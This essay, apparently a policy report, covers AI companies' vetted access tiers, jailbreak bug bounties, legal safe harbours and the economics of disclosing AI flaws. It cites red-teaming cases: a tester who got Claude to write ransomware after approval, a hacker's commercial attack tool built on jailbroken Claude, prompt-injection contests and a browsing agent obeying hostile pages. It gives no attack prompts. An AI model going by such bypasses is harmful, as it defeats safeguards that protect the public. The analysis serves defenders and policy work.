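Approved individuals get less access from OpenAI than from Anthropic. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users, so a freelance researcher gets looser limits only on some older models. Anthropic includes its Mythos models in every tier, although someone with Defense Access still can't use them for penetration tests.

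### Access for biologists

Biologists face similar blocks. According to an Anthropic report quoted by the American radio station WDBO, the company's 2025 models were far from able to help a skilled person with dangerous research, and their safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. Anthropic can't give the same assurance about its current models, so it restricts a wide range of dual-use research questions.

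Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen these restrictions. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* mentions several verification programmes and directs users to the company's portal to see which they can apply for. Daybreak is for cybersecurity, so it doesn't help a biologist either.

While a security researcher can point to vulnerabilities she has reported, a biology programme needs different evidence. An applicant could name the institute, the laboratory safety officer and the experiment. The invented company should approve questions about that experiment rather than about biology in general, because a qualified scientist may need help with only one step of one project.

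### How long applicants wait and why some fail

Some applicants get an answer within hours. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude refused to explain how a worm stole login credentials from programmers' computers. Its author applied to Anthropic's programme at noon and was approved at 3:27 pm, after which Claude answered the same question. In July, Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days. In early October the target was seven business days, and Anthropic later set separate targets for each tier.

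In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says that Anthropic approved them instantly but that they couldn't get approved at OpenAI. They passed the document check by Persona, an identity verification firm, but then saw a message that their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. OpenAI's support staff said that they couldn't override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. But the application page kept showing the researcher a prompt to try again, and a colleague succeeded after trying several devices.

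A user in another thread, *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, reports problems since mid-July. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, an approved user says they lost access when their paid subscription lapsed and could not regain it after resubscribing.

These complaints can't show how common the problem is, because people who are approved have little reason to post. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* says the company expects to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, and it provides an appeal form. Neither company seems to have published the share of applicants it refuses or how many of its decisions are wrong. At least some of the failures at OpenAI look like technical faults, so a company should have separate messages for "we couldn't complete the check" and "we decided against you".

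### When vetting does more good than harm

Suppose 10,000 blocked users apply to the invented company, and 1% of them are malicious. Its staff admit 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the malicious ones, so 8,910 honest users and 5 malicious ones get through. The programme does more good than harm if one malicious user does less than 1,782 times as much harm as one honest user does good (8,910 divided by 5). This break-even figure depends heavily on the assumptions:

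| Assumption that changes | Honest users admitted | Malicious users admitted | Break-even figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,910 | 5 | 1,782 |
| 10% of applicants are malicious | 8,100 | 50 | 162 |
| Staff admit 20% of malicious applicants | 8,910 | 20 | about 446 |
| Staff admit only half of honest applicants | 4,950 | 5 | 990 |

The company could also lift the limit for all 10,000. Compared with vetting, this would help 990 more honest users but let in 95 more malicious ones, about one for every ten honest users. Vetting is therefore the best choice if a malicious user does between about 10 and 1,782 times as much harm as an honest one does good. Below that range, the company should lift the limit for everyone, and above it, it should grant no exceptions. The figure of 10 is rough, because lifting the limit would also affect people who would never have applied.

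A programme that passes this test may still be too lenient. Suppose looser vetting admits 95% of honest applicants and 20% of malicious ones, which passes easily with a break-even figure of about 470. Compared with the stricter rules, it admits 495 more honest users and 15 more malicious ones, or only 33 more honest users for each additional malicious one. If a malicious user does 100 times as much harm as an honest one does good, the company should keep the stricter rules.

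To use these figures, the company has to estimate the harm and benefit of access. Suppose access saves each of the 8,910 honest users $500 of work a year, or about $4.5 million in total. If each malicious user has a 2% chance of carrying out a $10 million attack that would have failed without the access, the expected damage from five of them is $1 million. If a higher tier raises that chance to 20%, the expected damage rises to $10 million, and the company needs either better vetting or a smaller group of users who gain more from access. This explains why Anthropic asks much more of applicants for Red Team Access.

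In biology the possible damage is much larger. If a malicious user had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion epidemic, the expected damage would be $10 million per malicious user. The same vetting would be far too weak for general access, though it might be adequate for exceptions limited to one harmless step of an experiment.

### Stolen accounts and false credentials

Vetting can't stop a thief who takes over an approved account. If thieves steal one in 1,000 honest users' accounts each year, about nine more malicious users gain access, and the break-even figure falls from 1,782 to about 640. Preventing these thefts would help more than catching all five malicious applicants.

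From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will therefore require login methods for Defense Access that a fake login page can't defeat, and will no longer allow long-lived keys. On its Team plans, an approval covers every user in the organisation, so a thief could target the least careful employee. The hospital would do better with a plan that lets its administrator choose who gets access.

False credentials are a separate problem, since anyone can copy a hospital's letterhead. Staff should look up the hospital's telephone number themselves and call its head of security. They could also ask the tester to place a random code on the server she wants to test, which would show that she controls it. Anthropic similarly has applicants who use a cloud provider run a command that proves they administer the account. But an intruder who already controlled the hospital's server could place the code too, and could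 use the model's advice on other servers.

Refused applicants may also apply again, which Anthropic allows after seven days. If a malicious applicant had an independent 5% chance of approval each time, the chance of at least one approval in ten attempts would be about 40%. Staff can keep this chance much lower by comparing each application with earlier ones from the same person.

### Who gets left out

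Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access or apply for Daybreak Red, even if they test systems for a living. Anthropic accepts small testing firms without the usual accreditations if they have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers, and provide recent evidence of their work. A skilled newcomer who works alone can't meet these conditions.

A foreign organisation's chances of getting access depend partly on where it is based. Anthropic considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* reports that an earlier expansion reached more than 15 countries. The 15 it names are in Europe, North America, Asia and the Pacific. None are in Africa or Latin America, where hospitals run much of the same software and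 face the same attackers.

A company would find it hard to justify excluding a whole group merely because its members are riskier than average. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,900 honest applicants and 50 of the 100 malicious ones come from countries the company is considering excluding. An applicant from one of these countries is then nearly four times as likely to be malicious as one from elsewhere. Excluding these countries would keep out 1,800 honest users and, on average, 2.5 malicious ones who would have passed the original vetting. The exclusion makes sense only if one malicious user does more than 720 times as much harm as an honest one does good. The company would have to account separately for the risk that a country's government forces honest users to hand over their access.

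The company can reduce the harm of excluding people it can't check by letting a trusted organisation, such as a national computer emergency team, vouch for them. It can also offer independent testers an isolated practice system, although they couldn't use it to examine a client's servers.

### What a refusal can say

Anthropic publishes five general grounds for refusal: the nature of the work, failed verification, the applicant's legal environment, the customers the work serves (particularly military, intelligence and police customers), and the tier requested. To correct a mistake, an applicant also needs to know which of these grounds applies to them.

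The company can safely explain a problem when the fix is hard to fake. Telling the tester to apply from the hospital's account doesn't help a forger much, because the forger would need to control such an account. Staff should be less specific about the signs that made them doubt an applicant's intentions. If they reveal that a certain phrase in the description of the work looked suspicious, the next applicant will leave it out.

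The invented company might therefore write to the tester:

> We haven't changed your limits, because we couldn't confirm that the hospital authorised this work. An administrator can apply from the hospital's account. We will contact the hospital's head of security ourselves. You don't need approval for a scanner that checks which software versions you run. If you tell us you think we have misunderstood, a second person will review your application.

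If staff suspect fraud, they can give the applicant only the decision, the general reason for it and the offer of a second review. This will sometimes frustrate an honest applicant, so the second reviewer should see the full reasons and have the authority to reverse the decision.

### The argument against identity checks

Honest users bear most of the burden of these checks. In a 2025 forum post, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer reports passing an identity check and still being denied access. The company also collects passport details, and often conversations about unfixed weaknesses, both of which would be valuable to thieves.

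Determined attackers may pass the checks anyway. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security tester reports joining Anthropic's programme within a few days in April and finding the checks less than robust. Claude then wrote ransomware for the tester, although Anthropic had said this would stay blocked. The experiment involved an older model and an early version of the programme, but it shows that approval can weaken safeguards more than a company intends.

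Another objection is about who makes the decisions. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, points out that a private company is deciding which critical systems get defended first. If the company overlooks the software that runs a hospital, patients who had no say in the decision suffer the consequences.

OpenAI answers part of this on its application form, where it says it doesn't expect identity checks to prevent all misuse but thinks they reduce the risk enough for it to offer more powerful tools to more defenders. In the example above, the checks keep out 95 of the 100 malicious applicants and still admit most of the honest ones. Without the checks, the company would have to treat the tester and the burglar alike. The checks also let the company identify customers it needs to investigate or ban. Van de Meer, who had to show identification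 himself, would have been more worried if the block hadn't existed.

This is a good defence of checks for dangerous work, but it doesn't justify demanding a passport from everyone whose request a classifier blocks by mistake. The invented company should require identification only when a user asks for looser limits, delete the document images once staff make a final decision, and keep only the result. It should also publish how many applicants it refuses and how often a second reviewer reverses the decision, so outsiders can judge whether it is excluding too many honest people.

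## Rewarding and protecting people who report

Unlike the hospital tester, who needs the company's help, someone who reports a jailbreak is helping the company. She may work for weeks without knowing whether it will pay her, ignore her or close her account. Her expectations affect whether she looks for flaws and where she takes the ones she finds.

### The reporter's calculation

A researcher can estimate what a search for a flaw is worth to her on average:

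chance of success × reward + gain in reputation − cost of time − legal risk

Legal risk here means the chance of legal trouble multiplied by what the trouble would cost.

Suppose the prize is $50,000, the search takes 100 hours, and she could otherwise earn $50 an hour. Her time costs $5,000, so if she ignores reputation and legal risk, she breaks even at a 10% chance of success. With a 20% chance she gains $5,000 on average, and with a 5% chance she loses $2,500.

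The other terms can shift the break-even point. A 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $100,000 raises it to 12%. If she also has to spend $1,000 on access to the model, it rises to 14%. If the search also brings her consulting work worth $2,000 on average, the break-even point falls back to 10%.

Even a researcher who breaks even on average may earn nothing for a long time. If each search has a 10% chance of winning a prize, she has a 35% chance of winning nothing in ten searches, which would take about half a year of full-time work. Bounties like this suit people who have another income.

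The rules of a prize matter as much as its size. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 only to the first person who found a single prompt that got answers to all ten of the program's biology and chemistry questions. If 20 equally good researchers competed for a $50,000 prize that one of them was sure to win, each would have a 5% chance and would win $2,500 on average. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so a second researcher with a different method can still be paid.

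Once the researcher has found a jailbreak, she has already spent her 100 hours, so she compares reporting it with publishing it, selling it or forgetting about it. If the report takes five more hours and she sees a 50% chance that the company will accept it, reporting is worth about $25,000 to her. If she has heard that the company rejects most claims without explanation, she may put the chance at 10%, and the value drops to about $5,000. A company can therefore attract more reports by explaining its decisions, without raising the prize.

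A researcher who publishes a flaw gets attention at once and needs nobody's approval. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum essay from 2026, notes that many people already post such finds on Twitter for fun. Working jailbreaks can also make money for criminals. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker who built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. A bounty mainly has to compete with publishing and with doing nothing. It doesn't have to match what a criminal buyer might pay, because most researchers wouldn't sell to one, and those who did would risk prosecution.

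### What current programmes offer

The table compares two private bounties for universal jailbreaks with a public bounty for security flaws. Anthropic's terms date from May 2026. OpenAI (2026) set the Bio Bounty's terms in July, when it turned a temporary contest into a permanent programme. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the November amounts for the security bounty. The confidentiality rules in the last column come from the terms OpenAI published on Bugcrowd in 2024 and may have changed since.

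| | Anthropic's universal-jailbreak bounty | OpenAI's Bio Bounty | OpenAI's security bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top reward | $35,000 per new jailbreak | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success | $30,000 for critical flaws, $100,000 for exceptional ones, $172,000 with bonuses |
| Admission | By application | By application | Open to the public |
| Free model access | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
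| Confidentiality | An agreement with no stated end, which also covers repaired flaws | A non-disclosure agreement | Until OpenAI authorises release, with a target of 90 days |
| What the reporter may publish | That the programme exists and that they take part | Not stated in the announcement | The flaw, once OpenAI agrees |

Prizes for universal jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*) and up to $25,000 in May 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its prize from $25,000 to $50,000. The most likely reason is that safeguards have become harder to beat. If finding a jailbreak takes 200 hours instead of 100, doubling the prize only keeps the researcher's hourly pay the same.

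Free access saves researchers money and may also protect their accounts. Anthropic gives accepted testers a separate copy with the same model and classifiers as its most advanced public product, for authorised tests only. OpenAI's Bio Bounty requires applicants to have a ChatGPT account already. If they have to test on that account, they need to know whether OpenAI will suspend it when its monitoring flags the authorised tests.

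Under OpenAI's November changes to its security bounty, payment depends on more than the severity of a flaw. Good reports earn a multiple of the base amount, partly because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the fault. A five-tier loyalty scheme pays regular contributors more. This may keep experienced people from moving to other companies, but a newcomer earns less for the same flaw. Temporary campaigns also pay extra for flaws in new features.

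The company also applied the new amounts to reports it hadn't yet paid for, and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days. This is a sensible precaution, because without back pay, researchers who expect another increase have a reason to delay their reports, which leaves the flaws unfixed in the meantime.

OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty, which would probably cover the hotel customer's leak, pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. A researcher who has a universal jailbreak but doesn't want to join Anthropic's bounty can report it through an open form, described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. According to the forum essay, Anthropic didn't explicitly offer money for these reports when it announced the form.

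Most companies don't set separate rewards for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues studied 264 vendors and found 33 programmes that published their rewards for such flaws. Twenty paid the same as for ordinary vulnerabilities of equal severity, nine paid more and four paid less. But no programme's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for an ordinary one. The researchers suggest that the four vendors that paid less may consider AI flaws less harmful or easier to find.

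Equal pay works well for the hotel customer's leak, since a stranger gets her data whichever kind of flaw exposed it. It works less well for universal jailbreaks, because severity scales for software don't measure what a jailbreak lets an attacker do. The invented company should base rewards for universal jailbreaks on the harm they make possible and the hours a good tester needs to find one.

### Open contests

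A company can also pay for attacks through a contest. The security startup Gray Swan runs one on Arena, its website where people compete to make AI models break their rules. It relaunched the site in October 2026 with a competition in indirect prompt injection, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI developer Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until early November.

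Contestants attacked models with their safeguards in place, in simulated environments where a hijacked agent couldn't harm anyone. They could use their own AI agents but had to steer them. Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. It includes models without safeguards only in private contests, where it vets participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements.

An open contest finds people whom an application form might reject. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. OpenAI's Bio Bounty asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, and such a lawyer would have had little relevant to list.

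When nobody succeeds, a contest is also more informative than a bounty. If a bounty receives no valid claims for six months, the safeguard may be strong, or hardly anyone may have tried to break it. A contest's organiser can count the attempts. The earlier prompt injection competition recorded failed attempts too, so its organisers could calculate a success rate for each model. A company that gives testers a separate copy of its model could collect the same figures for its bounty.

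Contest entrants bear more of the uncertainty. If 500 people each spent 20 hours on a $300,000 contest, they would earn an average of $600, or $30 an hour, but a few winners would probably take most of the money. Contests also end, so anyone who finds an attack a week later needs another place to report it. The invented company should use contests to test new safeguards and a permanent bounty for whatever people find afterwards.

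Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. In the first contest, in September 2024, skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Attacking agents takes more technical skill because contestants have to configure test environments. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without the company's efforts. He sells such tests, so he has an interest in saying that testers need more support, though the rising prizes also suggest that they do.

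The relaunched site offers beginners' exercises and certificates, and invites its best performers to work on real tests. Some of the people it trains could misuse what they learn, but newcomers practise on simulated systems, and the best performers can earn money legitimately from their skill.

### What the money has bought

Piao and colleagues cite research finding that bounties increase the number of vulnerabilities people report, often for less than a company would spend on finding them internally. Those studies concern ordinary software. Bounties are cheap partly because companies don't pay for failed searches. If the prize is $50,000, and each search takes $5,000 worth of a researcher's time and succeeds 5% of the time, researchers put in $100,000 of work on average for every prize.

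According to the same research, slow answers, disputes over severity and little feedback drive reporters away. An early study of HackerOne's programmes stressed the need for clear, readable rules. All of these affect how likely reporters think they are to be paid, and a company can improve them without offering more prize money.

There are few published results for AI companies. By mid-June 2023, more than 4,500 researchers had signed up for OpenAI's security bounty, which had accepted 50 vulnerabilities with an average reward of about $786, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. That comes to about $39,000, or less than $9 per researcher, though many of them may never have tested anything. OpenAI has since raised its rewards considerably.

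The forum essay reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded reports of only six flaws by the time of writing, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. At $50 an hour, that pays for five hours of work. The essay's author thinks so few flaws were rewarded most likely because OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. It may also be that too few people knew about the programme, or that OpenAI interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which claims it rejects and why.

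A company could settle such doubts by publishing a short table every quarter showing how many claims it received, accepted and paid, and its main reasons for rejecting the rest. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these figures about how to break a safeguard.

### The legal risks

The reporter's most immediate risk is losing her account. Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which someone testing for jailbreaks has to do. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A ban can also disrupt a researcher's other work if she uses the same account for it.

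Computer-misuse law is a rarer but more serious danger. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation, and a company can argue that someone who broke its terms had no authorisation. CyberScoop reports that since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people under the act for good-faith security research. But someone who tests whether a chatbot gives biased medical advice may not count as a security researcher. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing, or bind prosecutors in other countries.

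Copyright law is relevant because section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 it refused one for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, which would have covered tests for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output.

Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the exemption was refused because Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. A company can close a researcher's account without relying on section 1201, so an exemption wouldn't have restored the account. Suzy Wilson, another official, said the refusal wasn't a judgment on the research itself, according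 to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

The decision also helped researchers in one respect, as the office considered common research techniques lawful under section 1201, according to *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* stresses that this is only a clarification. Researchers who break encryption for purposes other than security may still be liable, and the decision doesn't affect anti-hacking law.

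A company can remove some of these risks by making a promise, but others are outside its control:

| Risk to the researcher | Who decides | What the company can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Losing her account | The company | Not to ban her, and to reverse automatic suspensions |
| A lawsuit by the company | The company | Not to sue |
| Criminal charges | Prosecutors | To confirm that it authorised her tests |
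| A lawsuit by someone else, such as the owner of a website she tested | That person | Nothing, but it can provide a safe place to test |

### What safe harbours promise and omit

Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the 48 vendor policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the 120 that didn't, so only about 54 of the 264 vendors, or a fifth, offered one. About a third of the policies that didn't mention AI told researchers to comply with legal requirements, but three quarters of these named no particular law.

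A company's promise of legal protection for researchers may not cover tests of its AI models. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy's rules. The policy covers Anthropic's websites and applications but excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but they can't be sure that the promise protects the tests behind their reports.

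Anthropic's May 2026 security bounty rules contain a similar promise, with three further weaknesses. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. It promises not to take legal action but doesn't mention account bans. It also expects researchers to comply with all applicable laws, so a researcher who may have accidentally broken an anti-hacking law could lose the protection just when she needs it. Most companies' lawyers would want some of this discretion, since without it the promise could protect a thief who technically followed the rules.

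OpenAI's 2024 terms were broader in one respect, because they authorised testing by researchers who followed the policy. This is directly relevant to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The terms also extended the safe harbour to research on model behaviour, including jailbreaks, although OpenAI refused to pay for such reports.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. HackerOne (January 2026) responded to this kind of gap by publishing a standard safe harbour for AI research, alongside its older one for security research. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith tests of its AI systems. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a safe harbour may also help a company distinguish research from a data breach under some privacy laws. This could matter if a tester confirms the flaw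 the hotel customer found and briefly sees another customer's name.

The invented company might adopt that standard or write its own clause, after its lawyers have checked it:

> We authorise good-faith tests of our assistant, browsing agent and safeguards that follow these rules. We won't sue you, report you to the police or ban you for them. If our systems suspend you automatically, we will restore your account within two working days of receiving your report number. Under these rules, you test with your own accounts and invented personal details, and stop once you have shown the flaw. You keep this protection if you make an honest mistake and tell us promptly. Tests for answers that could help someone cause mass harm need our approval first. We can't give permission on behalf of other people, so we provide practice pages for you to use instead of their websites.

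The mention of mass harm prevents someone from collecting instructions for a biological weapon and calling it research. An attacker who is caught could also claim to have been testing. Anthropic reduces this problem in its security bounty by requiring researchers to register with a HackerOne email address and add their username to their requests. The invented company could ask professional testers to do the same, and require everyone else to have reported the flaw before staff contacted them.

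None of this should make things harder for ordinary customers. The hotel customer, for example, shouldn't have to register before repeating her request with an invented name to see whether the leak happens again.

### Keeping jailbreaks secret for good

Anthropic's universal-jailbreak bounty requires participants to keep every jailbreak confidential, even after the company fixes it, unless the company consents to disclosure. The terms give no end date, so the duty could last for life.

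There are good reasons to keep the details of an attack private. A new classifier may stop one wording of a method and miss another, and a method that has been blocked may work again on the next model. It may also work on other companies' models, as many attacks in the prompt injection competition did. In biology, one misuse could do enormous damage, while the public gains little from reading the exact prompt.

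On the severity scale Anthropic drafted, a jailbreak also counts as less severe while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so the company has reason to pay for confidentiality. But if publishing the method would bring the reporter $10,000 worth of work, an agreement that forbids publication has the same effect on her as a $10,000 cut in the prize.

The main objection is that secrecy can hide flaws the company hasn't fixed. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a short Greek news article, relays a complaint from a researcher who had reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude. Anthropic marked them as resolved. He says that when he retried one shortly before the company's stock market listing in November, the same prompts still worked, and that nobody answered his emails. The article gives only his side, secondhand, and "resolved" may have meant only that staff had closed the case. But a participant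 in Anthropic's bounty would have needed the company's permission to make the same complaint in public.

Ordinary vulnerabilities can also remain unfixed after being reported privately. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes flaws that the firm Alt Security found in software built around the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Alt Security said that all five flaws it had identified publicly had been fixed, while many of the dozens it had reported privately had not. Publicity may have sped up the fixes, but it is just as possible that the firm publicised flaws that already had fixes, or that it had reported the others more recently.

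Secrecy can also hide disputes over money. Anthropic decides by its own criteria whether a jailbreak deserves a reward, and participants may not disclose the test questions, each other's identities or any other information about the programme. Two researchers who both think Anthropic wrongly refused to pay them would therefore struggle to find each other. Anthropic, however, may publish whatever participants submit. Even an honest company would benefit from this arrangement, but researchers can't tell whether the company is honest.

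The agreement may even stop researchers from telling other companies about a flaw they share. In its security bounty rules, Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. The jailbreak bounty's terms contain no such exception, so a participant whose method also works on Google's models apparently has to ask Anthropic before warning Google.

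The invented company can keep the method secret without stopping the researcher from discussing everything else. Its confidentiality agreement should cover the prompts, test questions and safeguard details for as long as they could help an attacker. The researcher should be free to say that she reported something, when she reported it, whether the company replied and whether it paid her. She should also be free to share the method in confidence with any other developer whose model it affects.

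She may believe that a supposedly repaired jailbreak still works. If she said so publicly, attackers would learn that it was worth looking for, even if she withheld the prompt. The company should instead let her take the claim to an outside expert who has signed the same agreement and can rerun the method and review the decision on payment. The expert might charge $2,000 for a day's work, which is little compared with a $50,000 prize. If the expert finds that the method works and the company still does nothing within an agreed time, the agreement should allow her to say publicly that an unrepaired flaw exists, but not how to use it.

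The hotel customer has signed nothing, and the company can't bind her to secrecy after she has sent her report. It can ask her to keep the page's text private until the flaw is fixed, explain why, and tell her when it is fixed. If it insists on a lifelong secrecy agreement before paying her a few hundred dollars, she may reasonably decide to warn other travellers instead.

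## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and when

If the hotel customer warns other travellers, some of them will stop using the browsing agent and be safer. But thieves may also read her warning and learn that the agent follows instructions on hostile pages. The company faces the same problem when it decides whether to publish the flaw, tell only other developers, or tell nobody until it has a fix. Researchers have studied this decision for ordinary software since the early 2000s, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI.

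### When disclosure helps defenders

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire argued that whether disclosure helps security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He used this to explain how computer experts could be right that there is no security through obscurity and armies could also be right that loose lips sink ships.

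| | Attackers learn little | Attackers learn a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders gain a lot | Publish, as open-source projects do | Share with selected defenders |
| Defenders gain little | Publishing makes little difference | Keep it secret, as armies do |

A troop ship's sailing time belongs in the bottom right corner because an enemy submarine captain could use it to attack the ship, while the public can't use it to protect the ship. Many facts about ordinary software belong in the top left corner because attackers can test a program thousands of times and share what they find, so they would probably have learned these facts anyway.

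*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) calls Swire's model "semi-mathematical" because he ranks its variables only as high or low. One variable is how much attackers learn from each attack. Secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance because people who don't know they are being listened to can't learn from it. Disclosing a working jailbreak usually helps both attackers and defenders a great deal, because criminals could paste it and other developers could use it to test their own safeguards.

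Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that Swire treated disclosure as revealing every detail, which even supporters of disclosure don't recommend. This objection is especially important for AI flaws, because a company can often describe a jailbreak without publishing the prompt.

In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire later separated the security question from the commercial question of whether secrecy or openness will help a company beat its competitors. An AI company might keep a jailbreak secret because disclosing it would send customers to a rival, and then claim that the secrecy protects users. The person who decides on disclosure should therefore not report to the head of sales.

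### Whether finding flaws is worthwhile

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) questioned whether people should look for flaws at all. If a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, it does no harm until an attacker finds it too. If she reports it, the vendor releases a patch, and attackers can study the patch and attack everyone who hasn't installed it. Her work is therefore worthwhile only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, or if repairs gradually leave fewer flaws to find. Rescorla's data showed no clear sign of such a decline, and he couldn't rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given program at the same rate for years.

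Other security specialists disputed Rescorla's assumption that two people rarely find the same flaw. Cramer (2004) thought Rescorla had set the chance of rediscovery too low. Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that, in his experience, the bugs he found were often ones that others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that nobody had studied the question enough.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) answered the other half of the argument by examining seven and a half years of vulnerability reports about OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security. About 62% of the vulnerabilities were already present when the period began. People found these old vulnerabilities at a falling rate, which suggests that the supply does run down. But it ran down slowly, as the vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. A less carefully maintained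 program might show no improvement.

Disclosure also affects how quickly vendors release patches. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) showed mathematically that vendors tend to release patches later than would be best for society, because customers bear part of the losses. A disclosure deadline reduces some of this delay. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a vulnerability was public.

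All of this assumes that a patch is possible. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn that AI researchers have borrowed their views on publication from computer security, where disclosure often favours defenders. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and can use it, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread. A software firm can patch millions of computers overnight, but if a publication shows people how to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, millions of families may have to change their habits to protect themselves.

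### A model of exposure

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between publishing a flaw and keeping it secret. Suppose a company's browsing agent has a flaw. If the company publishes it immediately, attackers can use it right away, but public pressure gets it repaired in 10 days. If the company keeps it secret, the repair takes 90 days, and customers are in danger only if an attacker finds the flaw before then.

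Let p be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw on any given day. By day k, the chance that someone has found it is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Adding up these chances for days 1 to 90 gives the average number of days on which customers are exposed. If p is 0.1%, the chance reaches about 9% by day 90, and the average is about 4 days. If p is 1%, the chance reaches about 60%, and the average is about 31 days. Publication exposes customers for 10 days in either case, so secrecy is better at 0.1% and publication is better at 1%. The two options are equal when p is about 0.26%, which means a roughly one in five chance that an attacker finds the flaw within 90 days.

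| Average days of exposure | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Publish, repair in 10 days | 10 | 10 |
| Keep secret, repair in 90 days | 4 | 31 |
| Keep secret, repair in 30 days | 0.5 | 4 |
| Publish, no repair, first year | 365 | 365 |
| Keep secret, no repair, first year | 59 | 269 |

If a company keeps a flaw secret while repairing it, cutting the repair time from 90 days to 30 reduces exposure by more than a factor of seven, because an attacker is most likely to know about the flaw in the last weeks. A company that can repair flaws quickly can usually keep them secret until they are fixed without compromising safety.

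The model assumes that p stays constant, that nobody leaks the flaw, that attackers use it as soon as they know of it, and that the repair reaches every customer at once. It also treats all days of exposure as equally harmful, but a published flaw may attract hundreds of attackers, while a rediscovered one may stay with a single gang. If a day of public exposure does more than about three times as much harm as a day of exposure after rediscovery, secrecy is better even when p is 1%.

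The 10-day repair may be optimistic too. If a vendor would normally take 90 days on average, and disclosure makes it two and a half times as likely to finish at any moment, the average falls only to about 36 days, which is worse than the 31 days of exposure under secrecy.

Nobody knows p, the daily chance that someone else finds the flaw, when a flaw is new. Before AI models could search for vulnerabilities, p was probably very low for some software. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a collection of secret vulnerabilities and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of them within a year, or about 0.016% a day. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the chance over a year is 31%. If it is 1%, the chance over a year is 97%.

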